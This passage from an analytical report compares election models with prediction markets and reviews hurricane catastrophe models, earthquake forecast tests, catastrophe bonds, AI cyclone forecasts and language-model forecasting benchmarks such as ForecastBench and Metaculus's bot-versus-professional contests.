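| Silver Bulletin (Nate Silver) | Model | 96% | 82% |
| FiftyPlusOne | Model | 98% | 79% |
| Polymarket | Market | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | Market | 94% | 75.5% |
| Focaldata | Model | 99% | 67% |
| *The Economist* | Model | 92–93% | About 50% |

The Democrats won both chambers, so the forecaster that gave them the highest probability gets the best score. For the Senate, the Brier scores were 0.032 for Silver's model and 0.056 for Polymarket. The models differed from one another far more than the markets differed from the best models. An official planning for a change of Senate control would have done almost as well using Polymarket as using Silver's model, but much worse using *The Economist*'s.

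Morris, scoring his own model, reports that FiftyPlusOne's forecast beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from 1 August, in both chambers. But the model was more favourable to the Democrats throughout, and all 95 comparisons used the same two results. If the Republicans had kept the Senate, its Senate forecast would have done worse than Kalshi's on all 95 days. Morris also gives averages going back to late May, but nobody could have used the earlier figures because the model wasn't public until August.

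A New York Times analysis of individual races, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that market prices did no better than forecasts from polls and similar data for most of the campaign, but did better close to election day as the polls went stale. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, accepts that markets were more accurate on individual races in the final days, though not on control of either chamber. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, likewise found that markets had largely beaten late polls at picking the winners of several key races, but this compares prices with raw polls, which Erikson and Wlezien objected to.

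Prices and models aren't independent either. Traders can read Silver's website, and Gelman describes prices as bettors' reading of the polls plus clues such as early voting. Both markets ended up inside the range of the models, as one would expect if traders read them. In September, Yglesias (2026) found in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?* that prices were only slightly less favourable to the Democrats than Silver's model, and judged that they added little to the polls.

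### How many elections it takes to rank forecasters

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long it would take to rank forecasters fairly. They began with an easy case, comparing a skilled forecaster with a pundit who flips a coin. After one election, a forecaster who is right 75% of the time has a 37.5% chance (0.75 × 0.5) of having a better record than the pundit, a 12.5% chance of having a worse one, and a 50% chance of a tie. That forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time needs 559 elections.

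It takes longer to tell which of two forecasters is better when both are good. If the favourite really wins 89% of the time, a forecaster who says 89% needs 2,588 years of elections to be reliably ahead of one who always says 85%.

Counting each state as a separate test of a forecaster doesn't help much, because errors in different states are correlated. Grimmer and colleagues apply the formula for a crowd with correlated errors. If a forecaster's successes in any two states have a correlation of 0.5, 50 states give about as much information as two independent ones. Each further election adds only about two more, no matter how many states, counties or precincts the analyst counts.

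They also ran a more realistic simulation, which treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as exactly true and drew thousands of years of elections from it. With state-by-state scoring, it took 21 elections to reliably distinguish the true model from *The Economist*'s model, and 22 to distinguish it from the prediction market PredictIt's forecast. With scoring by the error in Electoral College votes, it took 44 elections for PredictIt and more than 1,000 for *The Economist*. It would take more real elections, because the simulation held voters, polls and models constant for centuries.

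The record for polls against fundamentals is similarly inconclusive. Poll-based forecasts came closer to the vote in 2008 and 2012, and the average fundamentals forecast came closer in 2016 and 2020. Over the four elections, the average error was 0.9 points for the poll-based forecasts and 1.0 points for the fundamentals forecasts.

A single election can provide strong evidence against a forecaster who was nearly certain and wrong. Trump's victory in 2016 was 28 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's 72% for Clinton as under the Princeton group's 99%. But one result can't show whether 76% or 82% was the better forecast. An official choosing between polling models should therefore ask how large a shared polling error each one allows for, which can be checked before the election, and give less weight to which did best last time.

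### The case for markets and the case against

A market price can change as soon as news arrives, while pollsters need days to interview people and modellers may have to rebuild their equations. In 2024, political scientists wrote forecasting articles for a journal's special issue and assumed that President Joe Biden would run again. Biden withdrew four days after the manuscript deadline, according to *Introduction to forecasting the 2024 US elections* (2024), and the editors had to let contributors revise their models. The 2026 prices that pulled ahead in the last days, when the polls were stale, are also evidence that speed helps.

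Markets can also collect information that polls miss. The record of betting before polls existed shows that they can do this when nothing better is available, and Rothschild's results for uncertain races suggest that they sometimes still do. This matters most in places with few good polls, but other information may also help in well-polled states. Public polls of the New Jersey governor's race in November 2025, for example, understated the Democrat by about 10 points.

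Races with few polls tend to have little trading, though. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research and advocacy group, examined 7,466 markets on the 2026 congressional races and found that 87% held less than $10,000 by 10 August (*Gambling on Democracy*, 2026). A modest bet could move the odds in markets that small. The group's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that 1% of accounts controlled 68% of the midterm betting on Polymarket. In such markets, officials may mistake the judgment of three or four people for that of a crowd.

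Prediction markets are easier to manipulate when few people trade, and the risk grows when a government acts on the price. Berg and Rietz argue, in the University of Iowa's *New study looks at why it's difficult to manipulate prices*, that false prices don't last because other traders profit by correcting them. That requires traders who are watching and have money to spare. Christopher Wlezien told Croucher he was puzzled that Kalshi and Polymarket could price the same outcome differently for long periods, since anyone could profit from the gap. Kalshi suspended six candidates in 2026 for betting on their own races. A candidate's bet may make the price more accurate if it reflects what they know, but it makes the price less accurate if they are betting to look popular, and an outsider can't tell which has happened.

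Markets often overprice unlikely outcomes, as they did with Clinton's opponent in 1996. One reason is that traders earn little by correcting these prices. If a hopeless candidate trades at 3 cents, a trader who bets against them ties up 97 cents for months to earn 3 cents. The markets' lower probabilities for the Democrats in 2026 fit this pattern, but they could also reflect a reasonable worry that the polls would be wrong, as they were in 2024.

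Some long shots won in 2026. Kalshi's traders gave Francesca Hong a 95% chance in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, but David Crowley won. Fortune (2026) reported that one of Kalshi's founders replied, "5% is not 0%". That is a fair defence, but testing it requires hundreds of contracts rather than a few memorable ones. On the morning of Brazil's presidential runoff on 25 October, both platforms gave Flávio Bolsonaro a roughly 80% chance, but Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won by nearly 4.4 million votes. Even if 80% was exactly right, Lula had a one in five chance, so a foreign ministry needed a plan for his victory.

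## Rare natural catastrophes

A hurricane strong enough to bankrupt a coastal state's insurers may come only once in a century or two. Good records of hurricanes reaching the US coast start around 1900, so they contain few such storms or none. Officials therefore rely on specialist catastrophe models to decide how much money a public insurer should hold and how far premiums may rise. These models simulate far more storms than anyone has observed and add up the damage.

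Generalists rarely compete with specialist models of rare natural catastrophes, even though the models have no proven record. It is very hard to tell a good forecast of the rarest events from a bad one.

### How a catastrophe model works

Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood (2007) describe the usual four-part design of a catastrophe model in *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period*. All three worked for Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a large vendor of such models. The model's first part is a list of simulated storms, each with a track, an intensity and an annual probability. The second calculates the hazard, such as the wind speed each storm would bring to each place. The third, called vulnerability, converts wind speed into damage, and the fourth applies the terms of the insurance policies. The user supplies the exposure, a list of insured buildings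 with their locations, types and values.

Suppose a simulated storm brings 120 mph winds to a wooden house worth $300,000. If the damage curve for such houses gives a 15% loss at that speed, the damage is $45,000. After a $6,000 deductible, the insurer pays $39,000. The model repeats this calculation for every building and every storm.

The list of storms has to include some that have never happened. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and used a weather model to search for small changes in the starting conditions that would turn it towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's, and lower pressure generally means a stronger storm. This method is a good way to find plausible disasters, but a modeller must still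 estimate how often each one would happen.

### From a list of storms to a loss curve

Suppose a state-run insurer's model has only five storms, though a real model may contain many thousands. Each storm can happen at most once a year, independently of the others.

| Storm | Annual probability | Loss ($ million) | Probability × loss ($ million) | Chance of a loss at least this large in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
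| A | 10% | 50 | 5 | 16.6% |
| B | 4% | 200 | 8 | 7.3% |
| C | 2% | 600 | 12 | 3.5% |
| D | 1% | 1,500 | 15 | 1.5% |
| E | 0.5% | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% |

The fourth column adds up to $60 million, the average annual loss. The insurer must collect that much every year just to cover claims in the long run, although it will pay nothing in 83% of years. Storms D and E account for $35 million of the $60 million.

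Plotting the last column against the losses gives the loss curve. A loss of $1.5 billion or more requires D or E to happen. The chance that neither happens in a given year is 0.99 × 0.995, or about 98.5%, so the chance of a loss that large is about 1.5%. This curve counts only the largest storm of each year, and insurers also use one for the year's total losses.

Governments use this curve to set their reserves. Texas law requires the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association, a last-resort insurer for the coast, to have funding for at least a 1-in-50 loss. Insurance Journal's *TWIA Committee Recommends Method for Determining PML for 2026 Storm Season* (2025) defines this as the loss that the association would expect to exceed in at most 2% of all possible seasons. In the example, the 1-in-50 loss is $600 million, because the chance of a larger loss is 1.5%.

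If a modeller doubled storm E's probability to 1%, the average annual loss would rise by a third, to $80 million, but the 1-in-50 loss would stay at $600 million. Premiums therefore depend heavily on the probability of storm E, for which the record provides the least evidence.

### What fifty quiet years can prove

Suppose one modeller puts storm E's annual probability at 0.5%, another puts it at 1%, and fifty years pass without the storm. The chance of that is 78% (0.995^50) if the first modeller is right and 61% (0.99^50) if the second is. Someone who trusted them equally at the start should now favour the first by only about 56 to 44. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take almost 600 years without the storm. If the storm had instead occurred exactly once in the fifty years, they should favour the second modeller by about 61 to 39.

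The Brier score does not help to compare forecasts of a rare storm. Over fifty years without the storm, a forecast of 1% every year scores 0.0001, a forecast of 0.5% scores 0.000025, and a forecast of 0% gets a perfect score of 0. If the true risk is 0.5% a year, there is a 78% chance that fifty years will pass without the storm and the 0% forecast will score best.

Pooling records from many places helps in principle. If storms of a given severity hit each stretch of coast once every 200 years on average, a hundred separate stretches watched for fifty years should have about 25 of them. If the rate is one every 100 years, they should have about 50, a difference that is easy to detect. But one storm can hit several stretches, and one active season can affect them all, so, like US states in an election, they are not independent.

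### The raised hurricane rates of 2006

The best-known attempt to improve on the historical record came after the 2004 and 2005 hurricane seasons, which included Katrina. Modellers had normally assumed that hurricanes would remain as frequent as they had been on average since about 1900. In October 2005, RMS brought four hurricane scientists together in Bermuda and asked them how many storms to expect over the next five years.

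Lonfat and colleagues report that all four scientists expected hurricane activity to stay above average for at least another 10 to 15 years. For the whole Atlantic, the panel gave 90% of the weight to the years since 1995 and 10% to the record since 1950. For landfalls, RMS averaged the scientists' individual estimates, which gave 2.1 US hurricane landfalls a year, against a long-term average of 1.7, and a 35% rise in major hurricanes (winds of at least 111 mph).

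The scientists' estimates for major landfalls differed by less than 5%, and several ways of averaging them gave nearly the same answer. But the estimates may all have been biased in the same direction. *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010) reports that all four scientists belonged to the camp that believed hurricane activity was rising. RMS did not follow Cooke's recommendation to weight experts by their answers to test questions. Jim Elsner, one of the four, told St. John, "We were just winging it", and said they had no time to discuss where the storms would go. His own research suggested they would go to the Carolinas, but RMS assigned most of the increase to Florida.

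The new hurricane rates quickly raised insurance prices. In March 2006, Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* reported that RMS wanted clients to assume more frequent hurricanes when managing their risks. A.M. Best, a firm that rates insurers' finances, had already adopted the five-year view for its stress tests. According to St. John, the industry needed another $82 billion to pass them, and State Farm's higher loss estimate led to a 47% rate increase for its Florida customers.

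From 2006 to 2010, four hurricanes struck the United States, and none hit Florida. RMS's rate had implied 10 or 11 landfalls. If landfalls come at random around a steady average, which the panel also assumed, the chance of four or fewer was about 2% at RMS's rate and 7% at the old one. Exactly four landfalls were about three times as likely at the old rate, which is evidence against RMS's increase, though both forecasts were too high.

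Insured losses show a similar pattern. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported that Karen Clark, who founded the rival vendor AIR Worldwide and later ran a consultancy, concluded that the vendors' five-year models had overestimated losses for 2006–10 by as much as $53 billion. The vendors estimated about $12–13 billion a year, while actual losses averaged about $3 billion. But the old long-term models gave about $10 billion a year, according to Clark's earlier article for the Society of Actuaries (2009), so they would have produced most of the same overestimate.

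RMS replied that its model estimated an average over many five-year periods, not the number of storms in a single period. David Smith of EQECAT, the third large vendor, pointed out that starting the count in 2004 instead of 2006 raised average losses to $15 billion a year, above all the vendors' estimates. Smith is right that a few years can't validate any model of hurricane losses, but the same argument applies to the decision to raise the rates, because two extreme seasons did much to prompt it.

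RMS changed its method for a later panel in October 2008. Seven scientists each distributed 30 tokens among 39 models of hurricane activity, and RMS used the tokens as weights to average the models. The expected number of major hurricane landfalls fell from 0.9 a year to 0.8, compared with a historical average of 0.63. Roger Pielke, a panel member who had already criticized the five-year forecasts, later ranked the same models with a random number generator and got almost the same result. So the forecast depended mostly on which 39 models RMS had included. Pielke also told St. John that RMS had strongly discouraged the panel from choosing the long-term average, although RMS said the option was open.

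Pielke (2011), in *Hurricane Damage Risk and Predictions*, advises decision-makers to start from the historical record, treat any departure from it as a hedge, and state their reasons. He accepts that the climate can behave in ways the record doesn't contain. An official who expects warmer seas to bring stronger storms can add a margin, but should show it separately so that others can dispute it.

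### Several vendors, one portfolio

Averaging several vendors' models also guards against one vendor's mistakes. Vendors can differ widely even over a single assumption. In 2007, their five-year models put average US losses above the estimates from their long-term models by 16% (AIR), 35–37% (EQECAT) and 40% (RMS). Clark applied these increases to a base of $10 billion and got about $11.6 billion a year for AIR and $14 billion for RMS. AIR's increase had been 40% a year earlier, but it fell when the company stopped forecasting sea temperatures five years ahead and instead assumed a typical warm-ocean season.

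To handle such disagreements, the Texas association's committee recommended in October 2025 running four vendors' models on the association's policies and giving the highest and lowest results 20% of the weight each and the middle two 30% each. If the four models gave 1-in-50 losses of $4 billion, $5 billion, $6 billion and $9 billion, the weighted result would be $5.9 billion, compared with a plain average of $6.0 billion. The choice of weights matters less than running four models instead of one, since an insurer using only the lowest result would hold less than half as much money as one using only the highest.

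But the four models probably share some errors. All the vendors use much the same storm record, and slides by Karen Clark & Company (2009) describe the scientific data behind every model component as limited. If the record since 1900 happens to understate the risk to one city, every vendor's estimate for that city is likely to be too low.

### Florida's official review

Nobody can score the final number, so Florida examines how the vendors produce it. *Fla. Stat. 627.0628* created a panel of experts, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, to set standards for models used in home insurance rates. The law requires the commission to revise those standards every odd-numbered year, according to its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). The commission accepts models for a limited time, and its August list (Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology,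 2026) shows that acceptance of models from Moody's, which now owns RMS, and Verisk, which owns AIR, expires on 1 November 2027.

RMS submitted its five-year model for this review but withdrew it in May 2007 (Claims Journal, 2007). According to St. John, the reviewers had been planning to reject it. In their draft report, they said that the change failed tests of credibility and bias, and asked how RMS had picked its scientists and why there were so few. Robert Hartwig, an industry economist, blamed the withdrawal on Florida's "wholesale denial over hurricanes". Florida does have a reason to prefer low estimates, because its voters pay the premiums. But the objections to RMS's panel of scientists were sound, and reviewers could raise them years before any landfall count was available.

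The higher rates reached customers despite the review, because reinsurers, which insure the insurers, were already using the new figures to set their prices, and Florida's insurers passed on the cost. An official review of models therefore also has to cover the reinsurance charges in a rate request.

### Earthquake forecasts

Earthquake scientists have done more to test their forecasts against future events. In 1985, US Geological Survey scientists gave a 95% chance that a magnitude-6 earthquake would strike Parkfield, California, before 1993. Six had struck there since 1857, about 22 years apart on average. The next came in 2004. Six earthquakes were too few to support a 95% forecast, even though their timing looked regular.

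A later test in California used many more events. Research groups forecast in advance the expected number of earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more in each square of a grid from 2006 to 2010. There were 31 such earthquakes. The best forecast came from Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson, who assumed that larger earthquakes would happen where small ones had been common. Researchers later found that multiplying this forecast by some of its rivals would have improved it, so combining helped here too. The improvement is less certain, though, because they chose the combinations after seeing the results.

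The test worked because earthquakes of magnitude 5 are frequent, but they seldom do much damage. To estimate how often damaging ones occur, modellers use the rule that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. Thirty-one earthquakes of magnitude 5 in five years implies one of about magnitude 8 every 160 years or so. The test did not check whether the rule holds at that size on a particular fault, which is what officials most need to know.

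### Catastrophe bonds and prediction markets

Investors offer a generalist alternative through the prices of catastrophe bonds. They deposit money, and an insurer pays them interest on top of a safe return. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer keeps some or all of the deposit. Historically, the extra interest has typically been two or more times the expected loss, because investors want to be paid for the chance of a sudden large loss. If the extra interest is 6% a year and a disaster would take the whole deposit, the annual risk of that disaster might therefore be 2% or 3% rather than 6%.

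Prices also change for reasons unrelated to the hazard. When Hurricane Ian hit Florida in September 2022, the main index of catastrophe bond prices fell about 10% in a week, then recovered much of the loss as claims came in lower than investors had feared. New bonds still paid unusually high interest in early 2023, largely because investors had less money to offer. Bond prices also depend on specialist models, because investors start from an expected loss that a vendor such as RMS or AIR has calculated for the offer document. A bond price is therefore more useful as a measure of what protection costs than as a check on a vendor's probabilities.

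Prediction markets on weather and climate also tend to follow specialists. Traders in the University of Miami's Hurricane Futures Market bet on which stretch of coast a storm would hit, and researchers found that they revised their bets after official track forecasts much as they should under probability theory. The economists Wolfram Schlenker and Charles Taylor studied temperature futures for eight US cities from 2001 to 2020. Prices showed a warming trend, and across cities and months they matched climate models better than they matched recent local weather. Those traders had evidently drawn on climate science, so an official who already has the climate models learns little from the price.

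Markets are even less suited to estimating the probability of a 1-in-200-year loss. Traders earn little by correcting the price, as with election candidates who have almost no chance of winning, and no single year's result will show whose estimate was right.

### Storms that have already formed

Once a storm has formed, forecasters learn within days how accurate they were. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issued 240 forecasts for the Atlantic and 298 for the eastern Pacific, each looking up to five days ahead. Its forecasters are domain experts who read many models before making one official forecast. They compare their accuracy with that of a baseline that uses only past storms and the storm's current motion. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average Atlantic track error two days ahead as about 53 nautical miles, 72% below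 the baseline's, which implies a baseline error of about 190 nautical miles.

The strongest AI model in 2025 was Google DeepMind's, scored by the average of its ensemble.

| Season and ocean | Storm track | Storm intensity (peak wind) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | DeepMind slightly ahead of the NHC up to three days; the NHC ahead of the usual combined models | NHC best at 12 hours and four days, otherwise about level with DeepMind |
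| 2025, eastern Pacific | DeepMind best from two to five days | NHC and combined models among the best; regional physical models ahead of DeepMind beyond two days |
| 2026 to 6 September, Atlantic and Pacific | DeepMind best, up to 30% ahead of the NHC at five days | A combined model best; DeepMind about level with the NHC |

The 2025 figures come from Cangialosi and colleagues, and the 2026 figures come from Local 10. The 2025 comparison leaves out the first few storms in each ocean because DeepMind's forecasts weren't available yet. The 2026 season adds little evidence about Atlantic hurricanes, because the Atlantic had only 10 named storms and one hurricane that year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

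The human forecasters in these comparisons also use the models. According to the National Weather Service, NHC forecasters began using the AI models as guidance during the 2025 season. The combined model that led on intensity in 2026 averages the best available models and corrects their recent biases. It can make those corrections only because new results arrive every few hours.

AI models have predicted the tracks of cyclones better than their strongest winds. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI ensembles with the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble. DeepMind's FGN forecast the storm's location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately within the storm, but it underestimated their speed, while the physics-based ensemble stayed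 within 10% of the reference. Cyclones cover only about half a percent of the points in a global simulation, so a model can score well on average weather and still forecast cyclones badly.

Those weak winds seem to conflict with DeepMind's good intensity record at the NHC, probably because Chalumeau and colleagues took the peak wind from the model's global weather map. DeepMind's cyclone model also trained on observations of nearly 5,000 past storms, including their recorded intensity, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). Without such training, intensity forecasts can be poor. The European centre's own AI model forecast tracks very well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than the simple baseline, Local 10 reports. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms. The centre could find and fix the fault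 within a year because it had a season of storms to check against, which no vendor has for a 1-in-200-year loss.

Google DeepMind now runs 1,000 simulations of each storm instead of 50. An outcome with a 1% probability has only a 39% chance of appearing in any of 50 simulations, but should appear in about ten of 1,000. The larger number helps officials plan for rapid strengthening, provided the system gives such cases roughly the right probability. Rapid strengthening, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in a day, was still hard for everyone to forecast in 2025, though the NHC's forecasters detected it more often than the models available to them in real time.

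The forecasters' predictions also changed less from one forecast to the next, which matters because officials can't order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track had a much smaller average error than the NHC's, but it jumped back and forth before settling on an eastward shift. The NHC moved its track east gradually. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the scores, judged that the official forecast had homed in on the storm's path sooner.

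## AI systems as generalist forecasters

A language model, unlike DeepMind's cyclone model, will give a probability for almost any event a user can describe, including storms, elections and stock market listings. By late 2026, the best forecasting systems built on language models were about as accurate as the best human generalists on questions that resolve within a few months.

### From a question to a probability

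One question in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for bots was whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March. An AI forecaster begins by breaking such a question into parts. Cassi AI's system, for example, writes sub-questions and search queries, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). For the OpenAI question, the sub-questions might be whether it has hired banks and how long other companies took to file after hiring theirs.

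The system then runs the searches and discards irrelevant or outdated articles. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, describes a live test in which one system's Brier score (lower is better) was 3.6 times as high without search. Good systems search repeatedly and use what they find to write better queries.

Next, the language model receives the articles and an instruction. Metaculus gives its own bots the same instruction, which is about 30 lines long and printed in its *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one scenario that would lead to each answer. Metaculus also tells the model to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

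Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give a different probability each time it is asked the same question. Metaculus's bots therefore forecast each question five times and take the median. If the answers for the share listing were 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 60%, the median would be 30%, and it would still be 30% if the highest answer were 90%. Cassi's system instead collects forecasts from several different models, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final figure.

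The last step, recalibration, corrects errors that recur in the system's past forecasts. The usual method, Platt scaling, works on the logarithm of the odds:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Platt scaling multiplies a forecast's log-odds by b and then adds a. The developer chooses the a and b that would have scored best on resolved questions. A b above 1 extremizes the forecast, and a negative a lowers every forecast, which helps a system that leans towards yes. With a at −0.3 and b at 1.5, a 30% forecast becomes 17%. Extremizing alone can only push a forecast away from 50%, but a can also move it towards or past 50%. On two seasons of Metaculus questions, Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

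Many developers also cap their forecasts, for example at 1% and 99%. Metaculus compares two forecasters by taking 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what happened. If a professional gave the outcome 10% and an uncapped bot gave it 0.1%, the bot loses 460 points, which lowers its average over 99 questions by 4.7 points. A cap at 1% would have halved the loss.

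The choice of language model mattered most in the early tournaments, when a simple bot with a leading model could finish near the top. Metaculus's best single-prompt bot came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026, as developers learned to build better systems around the same models. The review estimates that good surrounding software helped about as much as nine months of progress in the models.

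### ForecastBench

Several early claims that AI had matched top forecasters came from backtests, in which a system "forecasts" events that have already happened. The answer can leak to the system through its training data or a web page edited after the event. One such system had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd, but another researcher found that the result did not hold on different questions.

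ForecastBench avoids leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it, and Tetlock co-wrote the paper that introduced it. Each round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions.

A computer program writes the dataset questions from templates, using Wikipedia and public data on armed conflict, the economy and share prices. AI systems matched superforecasters on these questions in May 2026. By mid-July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that counts only dataset questions. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that language models may have an advantage on these questions, because answering them is largely a matter of looking up data and establishing base rates.

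The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people forecast or bet on them. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because many concern new, one-off events. By the institute's July report, Cassi's system had become the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

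Across both kinds of question, the superforecasters still ranked first, but their lead over several systems was no longer statistically significant. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would put Cassi at least this far behind 41% of the time. The p-values for xAI's and Google DeepMind's systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute judged that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

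### An old baseline

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) appeared eight days later. The company sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are specific enough to check.

Its main complaint is that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from July 2024. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, but here they worked largely alone and made few updates. This may have held them back, since teams beat individuals in the Good Judgment Project's experiments.

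The humans and the AI systems also answered different questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, found that 39 superforecasters had forecast on a single day and that 57 of their market questions had resolved. AI entries had answered as many as 3,076, from later rounds. To compare them, the institute subtracts the market price's Brier score from each forecaster's score on the same questions. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 against the market's 0.1003, an advantage of 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on its own questions. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' advantage runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, so the difference of 0.005 is little evidence that Cassi's system forecasts better than they do.

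Comparing published scores across dates can also be misleading. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. The index depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, which had increased.

The institute accepts that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, and it scheduled a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects little from a repeat of the same design. It would prefer an ongoing contest with regular updates, on questions that decision-makers have chosen.

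### A price to copy

Each market question on ForecastBench comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a system can score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

Dominus calculated that simply copying the price would have produced an average Brier score of about 0.0845, or 70.9 on ForecastBench's index. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50.

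| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own simple models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the simple models were barely better than always forecasting 50%. With it, they did worse than if they had used the price unchanged. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly worse than the market. That test is slightly harsh because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which no participant saw. After Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, no entry was significantly better than the market, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

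Cassi's lead does not come only from copying market prices. The superforecasters had the prices too, and some referred to them in their written reasons. A forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, because half the questions had prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster would be close to the price on those. But ForecastBench's market score mostly measures how well a system improves on a price, and an official asking whether a minister in a small country will resign usually has no price to start from. The simple models' score of 51.5 is probably too pessimistic for such questions, since those models had no access to news.

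### Questions that suit machines

Good Judgment also doubts that market questions require much judgment. The institute's examples include whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports statistics and climate records provide much of the information needed to answer both, so they are much like dataset questions.

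Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions since November 2024 as evidence of what AI lacks. The AI system only matched the market, and its written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market-based estimates. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while market estimates were in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but this one meeting adds very little to Good Judgment's case, because a 92% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, compared with 0 for the superforecasters.

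A stronger point in the company's favour was that Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten the bots by a large margin in every contest published before the company wrote in July. Metaculus has since published the results of two more contests.

### Live tests against professionals

Metaculus's tests address several objections to ForecastBench. The human forecasts are current, the bots can't see them, and both sides answer the same questions. In spring 2026, ten professionals with excellent forecasting records had three days for each of 99 questions and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that time. Metaculus picked the ten bots on the opposing team by their results on the tournament's other questions, so luck on these 99 could not affect the choice. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

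The last column of the table shows the probability that a bot team with that average score would typically have given to an outcome the professionals rated at 70%.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Bots' probability when professionals gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
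| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). Its p-value is 0.935, so two equally accurate teams would differ by at least this much in almost every such contest. This doesn't prove that bots and professionals are equally accurate. The spring result, based on 99 questions, was compatible with anything from the bots trailing by 4.9 points to leading by 2.4. Still, the professionals' large lead of mid-2025 had disappeared within a year.

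Individual professionals kept more of an advantage. On a combined leaderboard they took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. The type of question also seemed to matter. In spring the bots were ahead by 3.5 points on numerical questions and behind by 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, though there were only nine multiple-choice questions.

These contests only cover questions that resolve within months, and a bot that searches the web may still find a betting price for a similar event. The human forecasters also have access to AI, and one experiment with 991 people found that an assistant built on an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. If the professionals use such tools, the contest is partly a test of whether human supervision improves AI forecasts.

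Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal tournament of about fifty questions. In spring 2026 only two humans finished ahead of a bot from the company Preseen (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). Metaculus's forecasters then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. On 20 August, with the Cup still running, a bot called laertes was leading and AI held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches. With more than a thousand entrants and so few questions, the winner needs luck as well as skill.

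By November, Alexander (2026) had written in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. The Metaculus tests provide good evidence that they equal top humans, but much less evidence that they beat them.

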